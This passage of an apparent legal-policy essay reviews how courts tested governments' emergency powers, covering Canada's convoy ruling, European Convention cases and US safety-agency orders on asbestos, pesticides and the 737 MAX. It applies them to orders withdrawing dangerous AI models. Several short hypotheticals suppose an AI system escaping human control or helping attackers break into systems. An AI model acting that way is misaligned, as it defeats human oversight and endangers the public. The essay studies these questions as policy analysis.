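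The Federal Court of Appeal agreed with Mosley's result in January 2026. The court said judges should defer heavily to Cabinet's decision to use the Act, because ministers have to weigh many interests while events move quickly. But it said judges should check objectively whether the legal conditions for using the Act were met.

One condition was a "threat to the security of Canada", which has the same definition in the Act as in the statute governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The government relied on the part of the definition that covers serious violence for a political, religious or ideological objective. The judges held that violence against people had to involve at least bodily harm, and that blocking a road or a border crossing was not violence against property. Most of the government's explanation concerned lost trade and possible shortages, which did not count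 as serious violence.

The same definition would cause problems in an AI emergency. A loss of control might have no political objective behind it, and an attack that froze bank payments might not injure anyone or destroy anything. Cabinet could instead declare a public welfare emergency, which can arise from an accident, but its lawyers would have to argue that an AI system acting on its own was an accident.

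The evidence of violence was also thin, and several documents counted against the government:

- **The intelligence assessment.** CSIS had concluded that the protests were not a threat to security as its statute defined one. Cabinet could disagree, but the judges thought that the assessment should have carried substantial weight.
- **The missing second opinion.** Canada's top civil servant requested another threat assessment on 14 February 2022, but the government invoked the Act that day without waiting for it. Her memorandum to the prime minister promised a detailed assessment that did not exist, and warned that its own conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".
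- **The police view.** The head of the federal police had written that officers had not yet exhausted the powers they already had. The judges concluded that the police in Ottawa needed more officers rather than more law.
- **The provinces.** Most provinces told the government a few hours beforehand that it did not need the Act. Cabinet's written reasons did not answer them.

The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that ministers in a crisis cannot study every statute that might help or wait indefinitely for the provinces to decide. The government's main failure was not explaining why existing powers were inadequate. Officials who want to override their own AI testers should obtain a second assessment before signing an order, or record why they cannot wait for one.

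Reasonable people disagreed about whether the events justified invoking the Act. A public inquiry led by Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023 that the government had met the Act's threshold. Mosley admitted that he had at first leaned towards the government, and that he might have agreed to invoke the Act if he had been one of the people deciding.

The government relies heavily on that admission. The Attorney General of Canada's *AGs Factum* (2024), the government's written argument to the Federal Court of Appeal, accused Mosley of using hindsight and making his own findings instead of reviewing Cabinet's. The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the government has since told the Supreme Court of Canada that both courts made this mistake and that their approach "neuters the Act". The Canadian Civil Liberties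 Association, one of the challengers, replied that the government was repeating arguments it had already lost.

The complaint about hindsight is partly justified. Mosley acknowledged that he had a fuller record than Cabinet, and the Federal Court of Appeal cited a police report that officers probably finished a few hours after the proclamation. But the intelligence assessment and the memorandum, which weakened the government's case the most, both existed before the decision.

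The Federal Court of Appeal's reading remains the law until the Supreme Court of Canada decides the government's appeal. *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers* (Jain, 2026) contrasts this reading with the American "political question" doctrine, under which judges often refuse to review a president's national security findings.

### Britain and the European Convention

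Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights during a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. A state may never suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retrospective punishment.

The European Court of Human Rights first interpreted these words in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). Ireland had detained Gerard Lawless without trial for five months in 1957 as a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The Court defined an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It found that one existed, because a secret army was operating in Ireland and its attacks across the border in Northern Ireland had been increasing.

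The *Greek case* (1969) supplied the phrase "actual or imminent". Army officers had seized power in Greece in April 1967 and suspended rights, claiming that they had to prevent a communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the Court, put the burden of proof on the Greek government. It required four things:

1. The emergency must be actual or imminent.
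2. It must affect the whole nation.
3. It must threaten the organised life of the community.
4. The ordinary restrictions that the Convention allows must be plainly inadequate.

The Commission heard witnesses and concluded that no communist takeover had been imminent. This is one of the few cases in which an international body did not believe a government's account of the danger. The account was easier to reject because the government had come to power by overthrowing the previous one.

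In the Belmarsh case (2004), the House of Lords considered Britain's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Parliament had allowed the home secretary to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge if he could not deport them, and Britain had suspended part of the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. Eight of the nine judges ruled for the detainees.

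Seven of those eight accepted that there was an emergency, though not all did so comfortably. Lord Bingham thought that judging the likelihood of a terrorist attack was largely a political matter, and that courts should give great weight to ministers' views on it. Lord Scott gave the government the benefit of the doubt but recalled the faulty intelligence on which Britain had gone to war in Iraq. The government lost on proportionality and discrimination. British citizens could be just as dangerous, yet the law did not allow ministers to detain them, and a foreign suspect could go free by leaving Britain. If ministers could control British suspects without detaining them, they had not shown why they needed to detain foreign ones.

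Lord Hoffmann was the only judge who found that there was no emergency. He accepted that terrorists wanted to kill large numbers of people and might succeed, but argued that even terrible attacks would not threaten Britain's institutions or its existence as a civil community. He saw the detention law as a greater threat to the life of the nation. On his reading, even an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands might not count as an emergency.

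In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights sided with the majority and explained that "imminent" does not require a state to wait for disaster to strike. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain when the government suspended the right to liberty, but ministers had credible evidence that it might do so at any time without warning.

A European government that wanted to withdraw an AI model would probably not need Article 15. The Convention already permits proportionate limits on property and expression for reasons such as public safety, so the argument would mostly be about whether a milder order would have worked.

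### A distant peril in international law

A state that breaks a treaty can sometimes plead necessity, meaning that this was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". A government might use this plea if it disabled a data centre abroad or broke a trade agreement to stop the spread of a dangerous model. The International Court of Justice explained the limits of this plea in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997).

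Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its share because it feared that the dams would pollute groundwater, harm wildlife and reduce Budapest's supply of drinking water. The judges accepted that protecting the environment was an essential interest, so they mainly had to decide whether the peril was imminent.

The judges held that imminence goes far beyond possibility, and that a state cannot rely merely on fearing a peril. But a peril could count as imminent, "however far off it might be", once the state had established that it was "certain and inevitable".

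Hungary could not show this. The judges found that some dangers were long-term and uncertain, and that Hungary could have dealt with others in less drastic ways, such as putting gravel into the river or treating the drinking water. The higher cost of treatment did not matter. Hungary had also helped to bring about the situation. It had signed the treaty knowing of environmental risks, and had agreed to speed up the work only three months before it began to suspend it.

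Most pleas based on AI catastrophe would fail the "certain and inevitable" standard, since experts disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules on state responsibility, later adopted a less strict standard. Its 2001 commentary accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. This would help a government with strong test results, but not one that relied mainly on expert surveys.

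The European judges and the International Court of Justice relaxed the requirement of imminence in different ways. The European judges accepted the threat of a terrorist attack that was uncertain but could have come on any day. The International Court of Justice accepted that environmental damage could be decades away, but only if it was sure to happen. A future AI system that might escape human control in ten years fits neither description. A model already in use that could help someone attack a power grid tonight fits the European description quite well.

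### How far judges should defer

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the best-known case for deference in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They accept that governments make mistakes in emergencies but argue that judges are even less likely to correct them than in normal times. Officials have secret information and can act quickly, while judges are generalists who learn the facts slowly and from the parties. Stricter review will block good measures as well as bad ones if judges cannot tell them apart.

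Posner and Vermeule also reject the common argument that frightened governments always go too far. They argue that fear can make officials pay attention to a danger they had neglected, and that judges can panic too. They conclude that an emergency makes judges worse at supervising officials without reliably making officials worse at their jobs.

A case that Massachusetts's lawyers cited in *Jacobson* illustrates the risk of judicial error. In 1900 San Francisco quarantined its Chinatown over a suspected plague outbreak. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson*, Judge William Morrow struck the quarantine down because officials enforced it only against Chinese residents and because confining people together could spread disease. Those reasons were good, but he added that he would have found no plague in the city if the question had been his to decide. The city did have plague, which killed more than 100 people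 over the next four years.

Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring the tariff case against President Trump, argues that courts should fully review the facts behind a claimed emergency. If Congress allows a power only in an emergency, the existence of an emergency is a legal limit like any other, and a president who could decide alone whether one exists would not be bound by that limit. Courts settle difficult factual disputes every day, and Somin thinks they should be especially careful when a power is unusually dangerous. A government facing a genuine emergency should also find it fairly easy to prove that one exists.

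*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) shows the harm courts can do by believing officials too readily. The Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast to prevent spying and sabotage. Government lawyers did not tell the justices that other federal agencies had contradicted important parts of the army's evidence. Fred Korematsu's conviction stood until a federal judge overturned it in 1983.

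In *State of Permanent Fake Emergency*, Rosenzweig complains that many American judges still take presidents at their word. His examples include the crime emergency Trump declared in Washington in August 2025, although violent crime there had fallen by 25% in the previous six months. A court could have checked that figure without secret intelligence or special expertise.

Both sides' arguments are weaker when the danger comes from AI. Posner and Vermeule assume that officials know more than judges do. That may be true of a foreign government's plans to steal a model, but developers often know more than officials about what the model can do. An agency that has not tested a model itself has less expertise for a court to defer to. Somin's claim that real emergencies are easy to prove is stronger for an invasion, which everyone can see, than for a dangerous capability that has appeared only in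 a laboratory. Even then, the government could show its test results to a judge in private, so secrecy is a poor reason for refusing review altogether.

Canada's Federal Court of Appeal takes a sensible middle course. Judges examine the evidence for the legal conditions, using what officials knew or could readily have found out at the time, and then let ministers decide whether to act. But this works only if the legislature has defined the conditions. The court acknowledged that the government's plea for deference "could well have carried the day" if Parliament had left "public order emergency" undefined, as Congress did with "national emergency" in the National Emergencies Act.

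## Proving an imminent hazard under safety statutes

Some American laws let safety agencies stop a dangerous product or practice at once and argue the case in full afterwards. These laws are the closest existing parallel to an order withdrawing an AI model, though they were not written for AI. Officials must find a particular kind of danger before they act, and courts have been deciding since the 1970s what evidence is enough. The most useful cases involve workplaces, pesticides and aircraft.

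### Workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it can bind employers. OSHA can skip those steps by issuing an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect as soon as it is published. To issue one, OSHA must determine that employees face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is "necessary" to protect them. It then has six months to issue a permanent rule.

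OSHA needs substantial evidence for both findings, a stricter test than the arbitrariness standard that most agencies face.

OSHA lost the leading case even though nobody doubted that asbestos was deadly. In November 1983 it cut the limit in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. It relied on a calculation from that July rather than a new discovery. The calculation used eleven studies of about 53,000 workers to estimate deaths at different levels of exposure. OSHA concluded that six months of the lower limit would save 210 lives. Excluding workers whose employers were already breaking the old limit reduced that figure to 80 lives, among about 375,000 workers.

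The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the standard and then struck it down. But Judge Jolly (1984), in *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, accepted much of the government's case. He was willing to treat 80 deaths as a grave danger. He agreed that OSHA did not need scientific certainty or new information and did not have to wait for workers to die. He wrote that OSHA's years of inaction might suggest there was no real emergency but did not prove it.

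Jolly rejected OSHA's estimate of 80 lives saved, however. OSHA expected 57 of those to be drywall construction workers, but its own tables showed that about three-quarters of these workers already breathed air cleaner than the new limit required. Correcting for this left about 40. OSHA had based its decision on 80 deaths, so it could not defend the standard in court with a smaller figure. Jolly left open whether a smaller figure would have been enough if OSHA had relied on it from the start.

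Epidemiologists had mostly studied long-term exposure, so OSHA also had to scale down an estimate for a 45-year working life to cover six months. Jolly thought this magnified the uncertainty. He was also wary of relying on a calculation that the public had not had a chance to criticise. OSHA had at first given the court only the favourable expert reviews, and the judges had to ask for the others.

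Even if the figure of 80 had been right, OSHA would still have lost because it had not shown that the emergency standard was necessary. Most employers would probably have complied by making workers wear respirators, which existing rules already required in the dustiest workplaces. OSHA had not counted the lives it could save by enforcing those rules. Its lawyer said the agency thought it could not enforce the respirator rule in construction and demolition without air measurements. Jolly replied that fear of losing a legal challenge "hardly justifies resort to the most dramatic weapon" OSHA had.

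The result was harsh, since about 40 deaths from six months of exposure is still a large number. But an official drafting an order against an AI model would be safer with a modest, defensible estimate than with a dramatic one that is hard to defend. The government also lost because, as in Canada's convoy case, it had not adequately explained why its existing powers were not enough.

In 2021 the Fifth Circuit counted ten emergency standards that OSHA had issued in its fifty years. Six had been challenged in court, and only one of those had survived.

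The standards that worked best responded to harm that had already appeared. Jolly recounts that OSHA acted on vinyl chloride in 1974, within weeks of learning that exposure had killed workers, and nobody contested the standard. In 1977 it acted on the pesticide DBCP within months of learning that even small exposures caused sterility.

OSHA did much worse with pesticide residues on farms. Neither of its emergency standards took effect, because it withdrew the first in June 1973 after objections and the Fifth Circuit blocked the second, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The court found too little evidence that farm workers risked grave illness, according to ELR's summary of *Florida Peach Growers Ass'n v. Department of Labor* (1974). Symptoms that pass quickly and are easy to cure do not amount to grave danger.

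OSHA cited much larger numbers to support its COVID-19 rule of November 2021. The rule required employers with at least 100 workers to mandate vaccination or let unvaccinated workers wear masks and take weekly tests instead. It covered about 84 million employees, according to Faegre Drinker (2022). OSHA estimated that the rule would save thousands of lives and prevent hundreds of thousands of hospital admissions over six months.

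The Fifth Circuit suspended OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule for large businesses, and the Sixth Circuit reinstated it by two votes to one. In January 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to block the rule while the case continued, because OSHA had probably exceeded its authority (King & Spalding, *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccine or Test Mandate for Large Businesses*). The majority held that Congress had let OSHA set "workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures" (quoted by JD Supra). It reasoned that people could catch COVID-19 anywhere and that the rule barely distinguished between industries with different levels of risk.

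The three dissenting justices thought the rule "perfectly fits" the statute, according to AIHA (2022), an association of workplace health specialists. They had a point, since the statute covers "new hazards" and does not say that a hazard must exist only at work. But the majority's view would rule out using OSHA's power against an AI model that endangered the public at large.

### Pesticides

Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, and the company must be able to justify the registration for as long as it lasts. If EPA decides that a pesticide is no longer acceptable, it can start proceedings to cancel the registration, but it expects a contested cancellation to take at least 18 months.

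EPA can suspend sales and use in the meantime if the pesticide poses an "imminent hazard". The company normally gets a hearing first, which takes about four months. If EPA can't wait that long, it can issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately.

An imminent hazard exists when continued use of a pesticide during cancellation proceedings "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which includes people. A second part of the definition protects endangered species. The word "unreasonable" requires EPA to compare the pesticide's risks with its benefits, including what farmers would lose without it.

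Courts have read "likely" to mean a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two it takes to cancel a pesticide's registration. They have not set a percentage for "substantial likelihood." For an emergency order, the harm must be likely during the three or four months before a suspension hearing could finish. In *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), a federal judge told EPA to consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, what benefits the pesticide brought, and how much information the agency had. A very serious harm might therefore make up for a somewhat lower probability, but a one-in-a-thousand chance would be hard to call a "substantial likelihood."

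The harm can become visible after the six months end. Asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, but OSHA could count a future death if the worker inhaled the fibres during that period. The same reasoning would apply to publishing a dangerous model's weights, though an official would still have to show that an attack was likely to follow.

EPA lost *Love v. Thomas* (1988) because it had not studied the benefits of dinoseb, a weedkiller it wanted to ban. Farmers had used dinoseb for nearly forty years when studies in 1986 indicated that it could cause birth defects and make men sterile. On 7 October that year, EPA issued an emergency order stopping all uses of dinoseb, which affected about 300 products. Growers in the Pacific Northwest sued, arguing that they could not produce peas, beans or raspberries without it.

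The trial judge accepted EPA's evidence about the health risks. But EPA had given its staff only about two weeks to assess the economic effects on nearly 100 crops. They began with the most important uses, such as soybeans and peanuts, and worked down the list. They had reached peas and beans but not raspberries when, as an EPA economist testified, "we flat ran out of resources".

EPA also had reason to think the Northwest was different. Its pea fields contained black nightshade, a weed that EPA knew other weedkillers controlled poorly. The weed's poisonous berries are about the size of a pea, and processors would reject a crop contaminated with them. The growers estimated that year's losses at $39.2 million. EPA replied that the effect would be minor nationally, and Judge Alex Kozinski called that reply insensitive to the people who would bear the losses.

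The timing hurt EPA's case even more. EPA had declared an emergency mainly because farmers were about to spray potatoes, but the spraying was over by the time it published the order on 14 October. Northwestern growers would not use dinoseb on the crops in the lawsuit until the following spring. EPA could have banned dinoseb for some crops or regions and spent the winter studying the others, or held a suspension hearing. Kozinski therefore found the order arbitrary. He added that if people were in immediate danger, EPA would not always have to study every region before acting.

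EPA lost the emergency case over dinoseb but was later able to ban the chemical. It cancelled dinoseb's registrations in June 1988 but let farmers use up existing stocks, and the appeals court upheld that decision in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*.

Farm workers and their unions asked the Supreme Court to review *Love*, fearing that it would discourage EPA from using its emergency powers. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Love*, the Justice Department agreed that the growers should not have been able to sue and conceded that the ruling might sometimes have a chilling effect, but it considered the unions' fear speculative. EPA did not issue another such order until August 2024, when it acted against the weedkiller DCPA in what EPA (2024) described as its first emergency action of the kind in almost 40 years. The long gap fits the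 unions' prediction but does not prove that *Love* caused it.

EPA had known since at least 1999 that DCPA, which farmers used mainly on crops such as broccoli and onions, probably affected rats' thyroids. In 2013 it ordered AMVAC, the only company with registrations for DCPA, to supply more studies, including one that compared the effects on pregnant rats and their fetuses. AMVAC did not deliver the comparative study until August 2022, after EPA had begun proceedings to suspend the product over the missing data. The emergency order in the Federal Register (2024) relies mainly on that study's results.

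The study found changes in the thyroid hormones of rat fetuses at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. The mothers showed no thyroid harm at ten times that dose. EPA estimated that people who mixed or sprayed DCPA could receive up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. A pregnant worker could therefore get more than twice the dose that affected the rat fetuses, without feeling any effects herself. Her child might have a low birth weight, impaired brain development or a lower IQ, and probably nobody would trace the problem to a pesticide.

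EPA wanted exposure to be at least 100 times lower than the dose at which the fetuses had shown no effects, to allow for differences between rats and humans and among humans. Even with the best available protection, workers who handled DCPA lacked that margin in 37 of the 39 situations EPA examined. People who entered treated fields could still be at risk more than 30 days later, and spray could drift more than 300 feet from the field at levels that worried EPA.

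AMVAC proposed increasingly strict limits on the use of DCPA. According to EPA's analysis, the limits proposed by May 2024 would have dealt with the danger to neighbours and to workers entering the fields. Workers who sprayed DCPA would still have been at risk, so AMVAC proposed capping how much each of them could handle in a day. The cap would have raised their calculated safety margin to 98, just below the target of 100. EPA rejected the cap because nobody could reliably track how much each worker handled. EPA also gave little weight to AMVAC's promise to stop selling DCPA, since the company could resume at any time and farmers still had stocks.

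Officials could reject an AI developer's offer to block certain requests for the same reasons, if nobody could verify or enforce the block.

EPA had also avoided the mistake it made with dinoseb by examining the benefits crop by crop. It found that growers of vegetables such as bok choy and kale could lose up to 20% of their gross revenue. California growers of leeks and green onions had no registered substitute to apply before the crop came up. But EPA expected almost no effect on consumers and concluded that the risk to children outweighed the growers' losses.

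The weakest part of EPA's case was its delay. It had held the rat study for two years, and it warned the public about DCPA in April 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *EPA Stops Use of Dacthal* (2024). By its own estimate, EPA could have completed an ordinary suspension hearing in the four months between that warning and the emergency order. EPA could reasonably answer that farmers used DCPA all year and further delay would have exposed more pregnant women. AMVAC gave up its remaining registrations, and EPA cancelled them that autumn, so the company never challenged the evidence at a hearing.

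EPA could not have built this case without the power to demand studies. Its early evidence only suggested a problem, and it spent nine years getting the data that showed how serious it was. An agency that must prove an emergency before it can demand safety tests may never get the evidence to prove one.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an immediate order when its head determines that a safety emergency exists and requires immediate action. The statute does not require the FAA to show that an accident is likely or to weigh the cost of grounding aircraft.

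On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A month later the FAA estimated that, without a fix, a malfunction in the aircraft's flight-control system would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*). The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected to be ready soon.

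On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, citing similarities between two crashes of new aircraft shortly after take-off. The European Union's regulator followed on 12 March because it could not rule out a shared cause. Canada grounded the model on 13 March because satellite tracking data showed "possible but unproven similarities" between the two flights, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*.

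The FAA grounded the aircraft a few hours after Canada did. NBC San Diego reported that the FAA was the last major regulator to do so. It had the same satellite data as Canada, according to ATW's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence*. By then, investigators had also recovered wreckage that showed how the Ethiopian aircraft had been configured just after take-off. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency had been "resolute that we would not take action until we had data" (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019).

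Even then, the FAA had not established what caused the crashes. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited only similarities that justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The regulators mainly disagreed about what to do while the cause was unknown. Europe considered two similar crashes enough reason to stop flights until they could be explained, while the FAA let the aircraft fly until it had specific evidence of a connection.

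Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner. According to Wallace's CNN report on a later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, they had recommended a grounding because of the similarities, although other data suggested that different systems were involved. One engineer's draft analysis put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, according to Airlinerwatch. The engineer never completed it because detailed flight data were not available.

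HSToday reported that the inspector general found the FAA had followed its usual process, which leaves a lot to engineers' judgement. The three-day delay did no harm, because no other 737 MAX crashed in that time. Letting the aircraft keep flying after the first crash was far more damaging. An average of one crash every two or three years seemed tolerable for the few months a software fix would take, but the second crash came before the fix. The FAA let the aircraft return in late 2020, after Boeing changed a system that had pushed the nose down before both crashes.

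### What the successful orders had in common

Officials did best when they could explain how the harm happened, measure who was exposed and show what could go wrong before a slower procedure finished. EPA could do all three for DCPA. The FAA had only a suspected cause for the 737 MAX crashes, but it knew which aircraft were involved and that they would carry passengers every day until it acted. It also had evidence of two crashes of a new model within five months, which made up for much of what it did not know.

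These strengths do not guarantee success. OSHA knew how asbestos killed and had estimates of exposure for a six-month period, but it overstated the benefit of its standard. EPA had good evidence that dinoseb was dangerous, but not that it had to act before spring in the Northwest. The successful orders also had the advantage that nobody fought them to a judgment. The vinyl chloride standard went unchallenged, AMVAC gave up its registrations, and Boeing itself recommended grounding all 371 of its 737 MAX aircraft. Strong evidence may have discouraged challenges, but these cases do not show how the orders would have fared in court.

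An official could meet some of these conditions for an AI model that helps people break into computer systems. Testers can demonstrate how the model finds and exploits a flaw, and the developer can count its users. It would be harder to estimate how much extra damage those users would do in the next six months, because nobody has established a threshold for AI models like the dose at which a chemical starts to cause harm.

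| Case | Evidence offered | Time window | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm pesticides, OSHA (1973) | Signs that residues made farm workers ill | Six months | Struck down | Too little evidence of grave illness |
| Vinyl chloride, OSHA (1974) | Deaths of exposed workers | Six months | Took effect | Nobody contested it |
| Asbestos, OSHA (1983) | A calculation that the new limit would save 80 to 210 lives | Six months | Struck down | The true figure was nearer 40, and OSHA had not enforced existing rules |
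| Dinoseb, EPA (1986) | Studies indicating birth defects and sterility | About four months | Found arbitrary | EPA barely studied the Northwest and had time to do so |
| 737 MAX, FAA (2019) | Two crashes, satellite tracks and wreckage | Until the FAA lifted the order | Grounded until late 2020 | Similarities suggested a shared cause, and Boeing agreed |
| COVID-19 rule, OSHA (2021) | An estimate of thousands of lives saved | Six months | Blocked | OSHA probably lacked authority over a general public health risk |
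| DCPA, EPA (2024) | Harm to rat fetuses at less than half the highest estimated human exposure | About four months | Took effect; registrations later cancelled | Exposure was continuing, and EPA could not enforce milder limits |

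## Acting before the science is settled

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it did not know why two of the aircraft had crashed, but 346 people had already died. Officials sometimes have to decide before anyone has been hurt, while scientists still disagree about whether anyone will be. The usual argument for letting them act is the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may guard against a serious harm before scientists have proved it. The weak and strong versions of the principle put the burden of proof on different people.

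The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Officials must still produce evidence of a threat and show that the measure is worth its cost, so they still bear the burden of proof, though a lighter one.

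A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up a strong version of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread Statement, in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls on governments to act when an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. If nobody can tell whether a new chemical is dangerous, the strong version keeps it off the market until the manufacturer shows that it is safe, while the weak version leaves it on the market until officials find some reason for concern.

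Many countries apply something like the strong version to medicines and pesticides, which companies cannot sell without approval. This works reasonably well because regulators and companies broadly agree on which tests a new drug must pass. There is no such agreement for AI models, so a developer that had to prove its model safe might fail even if the model were safe.

### Asbestos in Lake Superior

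American courts worked out their approach in pollution cases in the 1970s. From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed the crushed waste into Lake Superior, eventually about 67,000 tons a day. In 1973 the federal government and several states began to argue that the waste contained fibres much like asbestos, which were reaching the air of Silver Bay and the drinking water of Duluth. Doctors knew that workers who inhaled asbestos developed more cancers, but not whether it was dangerous to swallow the fibres or to breathe them at the much lower levels in the town's air.

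After a 139-day trial, a federal judge ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, which meant closing it. The Eighth Circuit heard the appeal in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). Much of the evidence favoured the company. Researchers had found virtually no fibres from the plant in tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the lake water for at least 15 years. The main court-appointed expert, Dr Arnold Brown, testified that as a scientist he could not predict any cancers, but that as a physician he could not accept a known human carcinogen in the air and water when nobody knew what level was safe.

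The judges could not find that harm was more likely than not. They still held that a "reasonable medical concern" was enough to make the company stop, because the statute applied to pollution "endangering" health and covered potential as well as actual harm.

However, the judges refused to close the plant immediately. It employed more than 3,000 people and produced about 12% of the country's iron ore, and they did not consider the danger imminent. They found some merit in a union's argument that long unemployment might be a more certain danger to families' health than the lake water. They gave Reserve a reasonable time to start dumping its waste on land, but told it to begin cutting its air emissions at once, because the evidence about inhaled fibres was stronger. Either side could ask for new deadlines if scientists found the danger was greater or smaller than it had seemed.

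Reserve stopped discharging waste into the lake in 1980. According to EBSCO, later studies did not establish a serious threat from swallowing the fibres. An immediate closure would therefore have eliminated thousands of jobs to prevent a harm that may not have existed. The judges could not have known that in 1975, but they limited the damage a mistake could do by matching the speed of the remedy to the strength of the evidence.

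### Leaded gasoline

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years. The Clean Air Act let it control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Lead is poisonous in large doses, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, so researchers struggled to show how much harm the exhaust did by itself.

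A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the federal rule on lead emissions by two votes to one, and the majority called the case against the emissions "speculative and inconclusive". In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full court reinstated the rule by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented on the panel, wrote the majority opinion. He pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town without hitting it. A law against endangering people therefore lets officials act before any harm occurs, and would be of little use otherwise.

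The lead manufacturers replied that the harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected this too. He reasoned that danger combines probability and severity, so a "lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser harm. He described the risk needed to justify action as "inversely proportional" to the harm. Taken literally, this means that if officials may act on a 20% chance of 100 deaths, they may also act on a 2% chance of 1,000.

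In a footnote, Wright confined the idea to "reasonable limits" and cited an earlier case about a nuclear reactor. The judges in that case accepted that the worst kind of accident would be horrific, but thought it so improbable that regulators needed to give it only minimal consideration. Wright did not explain how improbable a disaster must be before officials may disregard it.

Wright wrote that EPA could draw conclusions from trends, theoretical projections, preliminary data and suspected relationships between facts, as long as its reasoning was rational. It could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The manufacturers also objected that plagues and storms had hurt people before, whereas lead from exhaust pipes had never caused a disaster. Wright answered that there are never past disasters from a new kind of threat, and that Congress had wanted to prevent the first one. An official worried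 about an unprecedented AI accident could make the same argument, but only after showing some mechanism by which the accident could happen.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey argued in dissent that EPA had picked the evidence it liked without explaining why. EPA had discounted one large study partly because the study did not properly account for lead from other sources, such as food, but Wilkey found the same flaw in studies that EPA relied on. Even judges who tolerate uncertain evidence may object to an agency choosing evidence this way.

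Later evidence showed that EPA had been right. In a national survey, Annest and colleagues (1983) found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded gasoline. EPA had treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as the threshold for concern, but American health officials now follow up on children whose levels are less than a tenth of that.

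Courts also let officials extrapolate from animals to people. When OSHA set a permanent limit on vinyl chloride, it relied partly on cancers in mice. The Second Circuit upheld the limit in 1975, although it admitted that "the factual finger points, it does not conclude". The court also accepted the limit without proof that companies could meet it, which Environmental Law Reporter said in effect shifted the burden of proof to the industry.

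### The Benzene case

In a case about benzene, the Supreme Court stopped OSHA from shifting the burden much further. Benzene, which is found in gasoline and solvents, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had tried to do this by emergency order in 1977, but a court blocked the order before it took effect.

OSHA had little direct evidence that anyone had developed leukaemia at 10 parts per million. It relied instead on a general policy for chemicals that cause cancer. It presumed no dose was safe unless companies clearly proved otherwise, and then set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet. This burden of proof was close to the strong precautionary principle.

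In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four, with no majority opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. Before OSHA could tighten a limit, it had to find that the existing one left workers facing a "significant risk", and it could not substitute a presumption for that finding.

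Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by "significant":

- If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from drinking a glass of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant.
- If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapours containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

Lawyers often quote these numbers as if they were a rule, even though only two other justices joined that part of Stevens's opinion and he expressly denied that he was imposing a "mathematical straitjacket". His two examples also differ by a factor of a million, and he did not say where between them the boundary lies.

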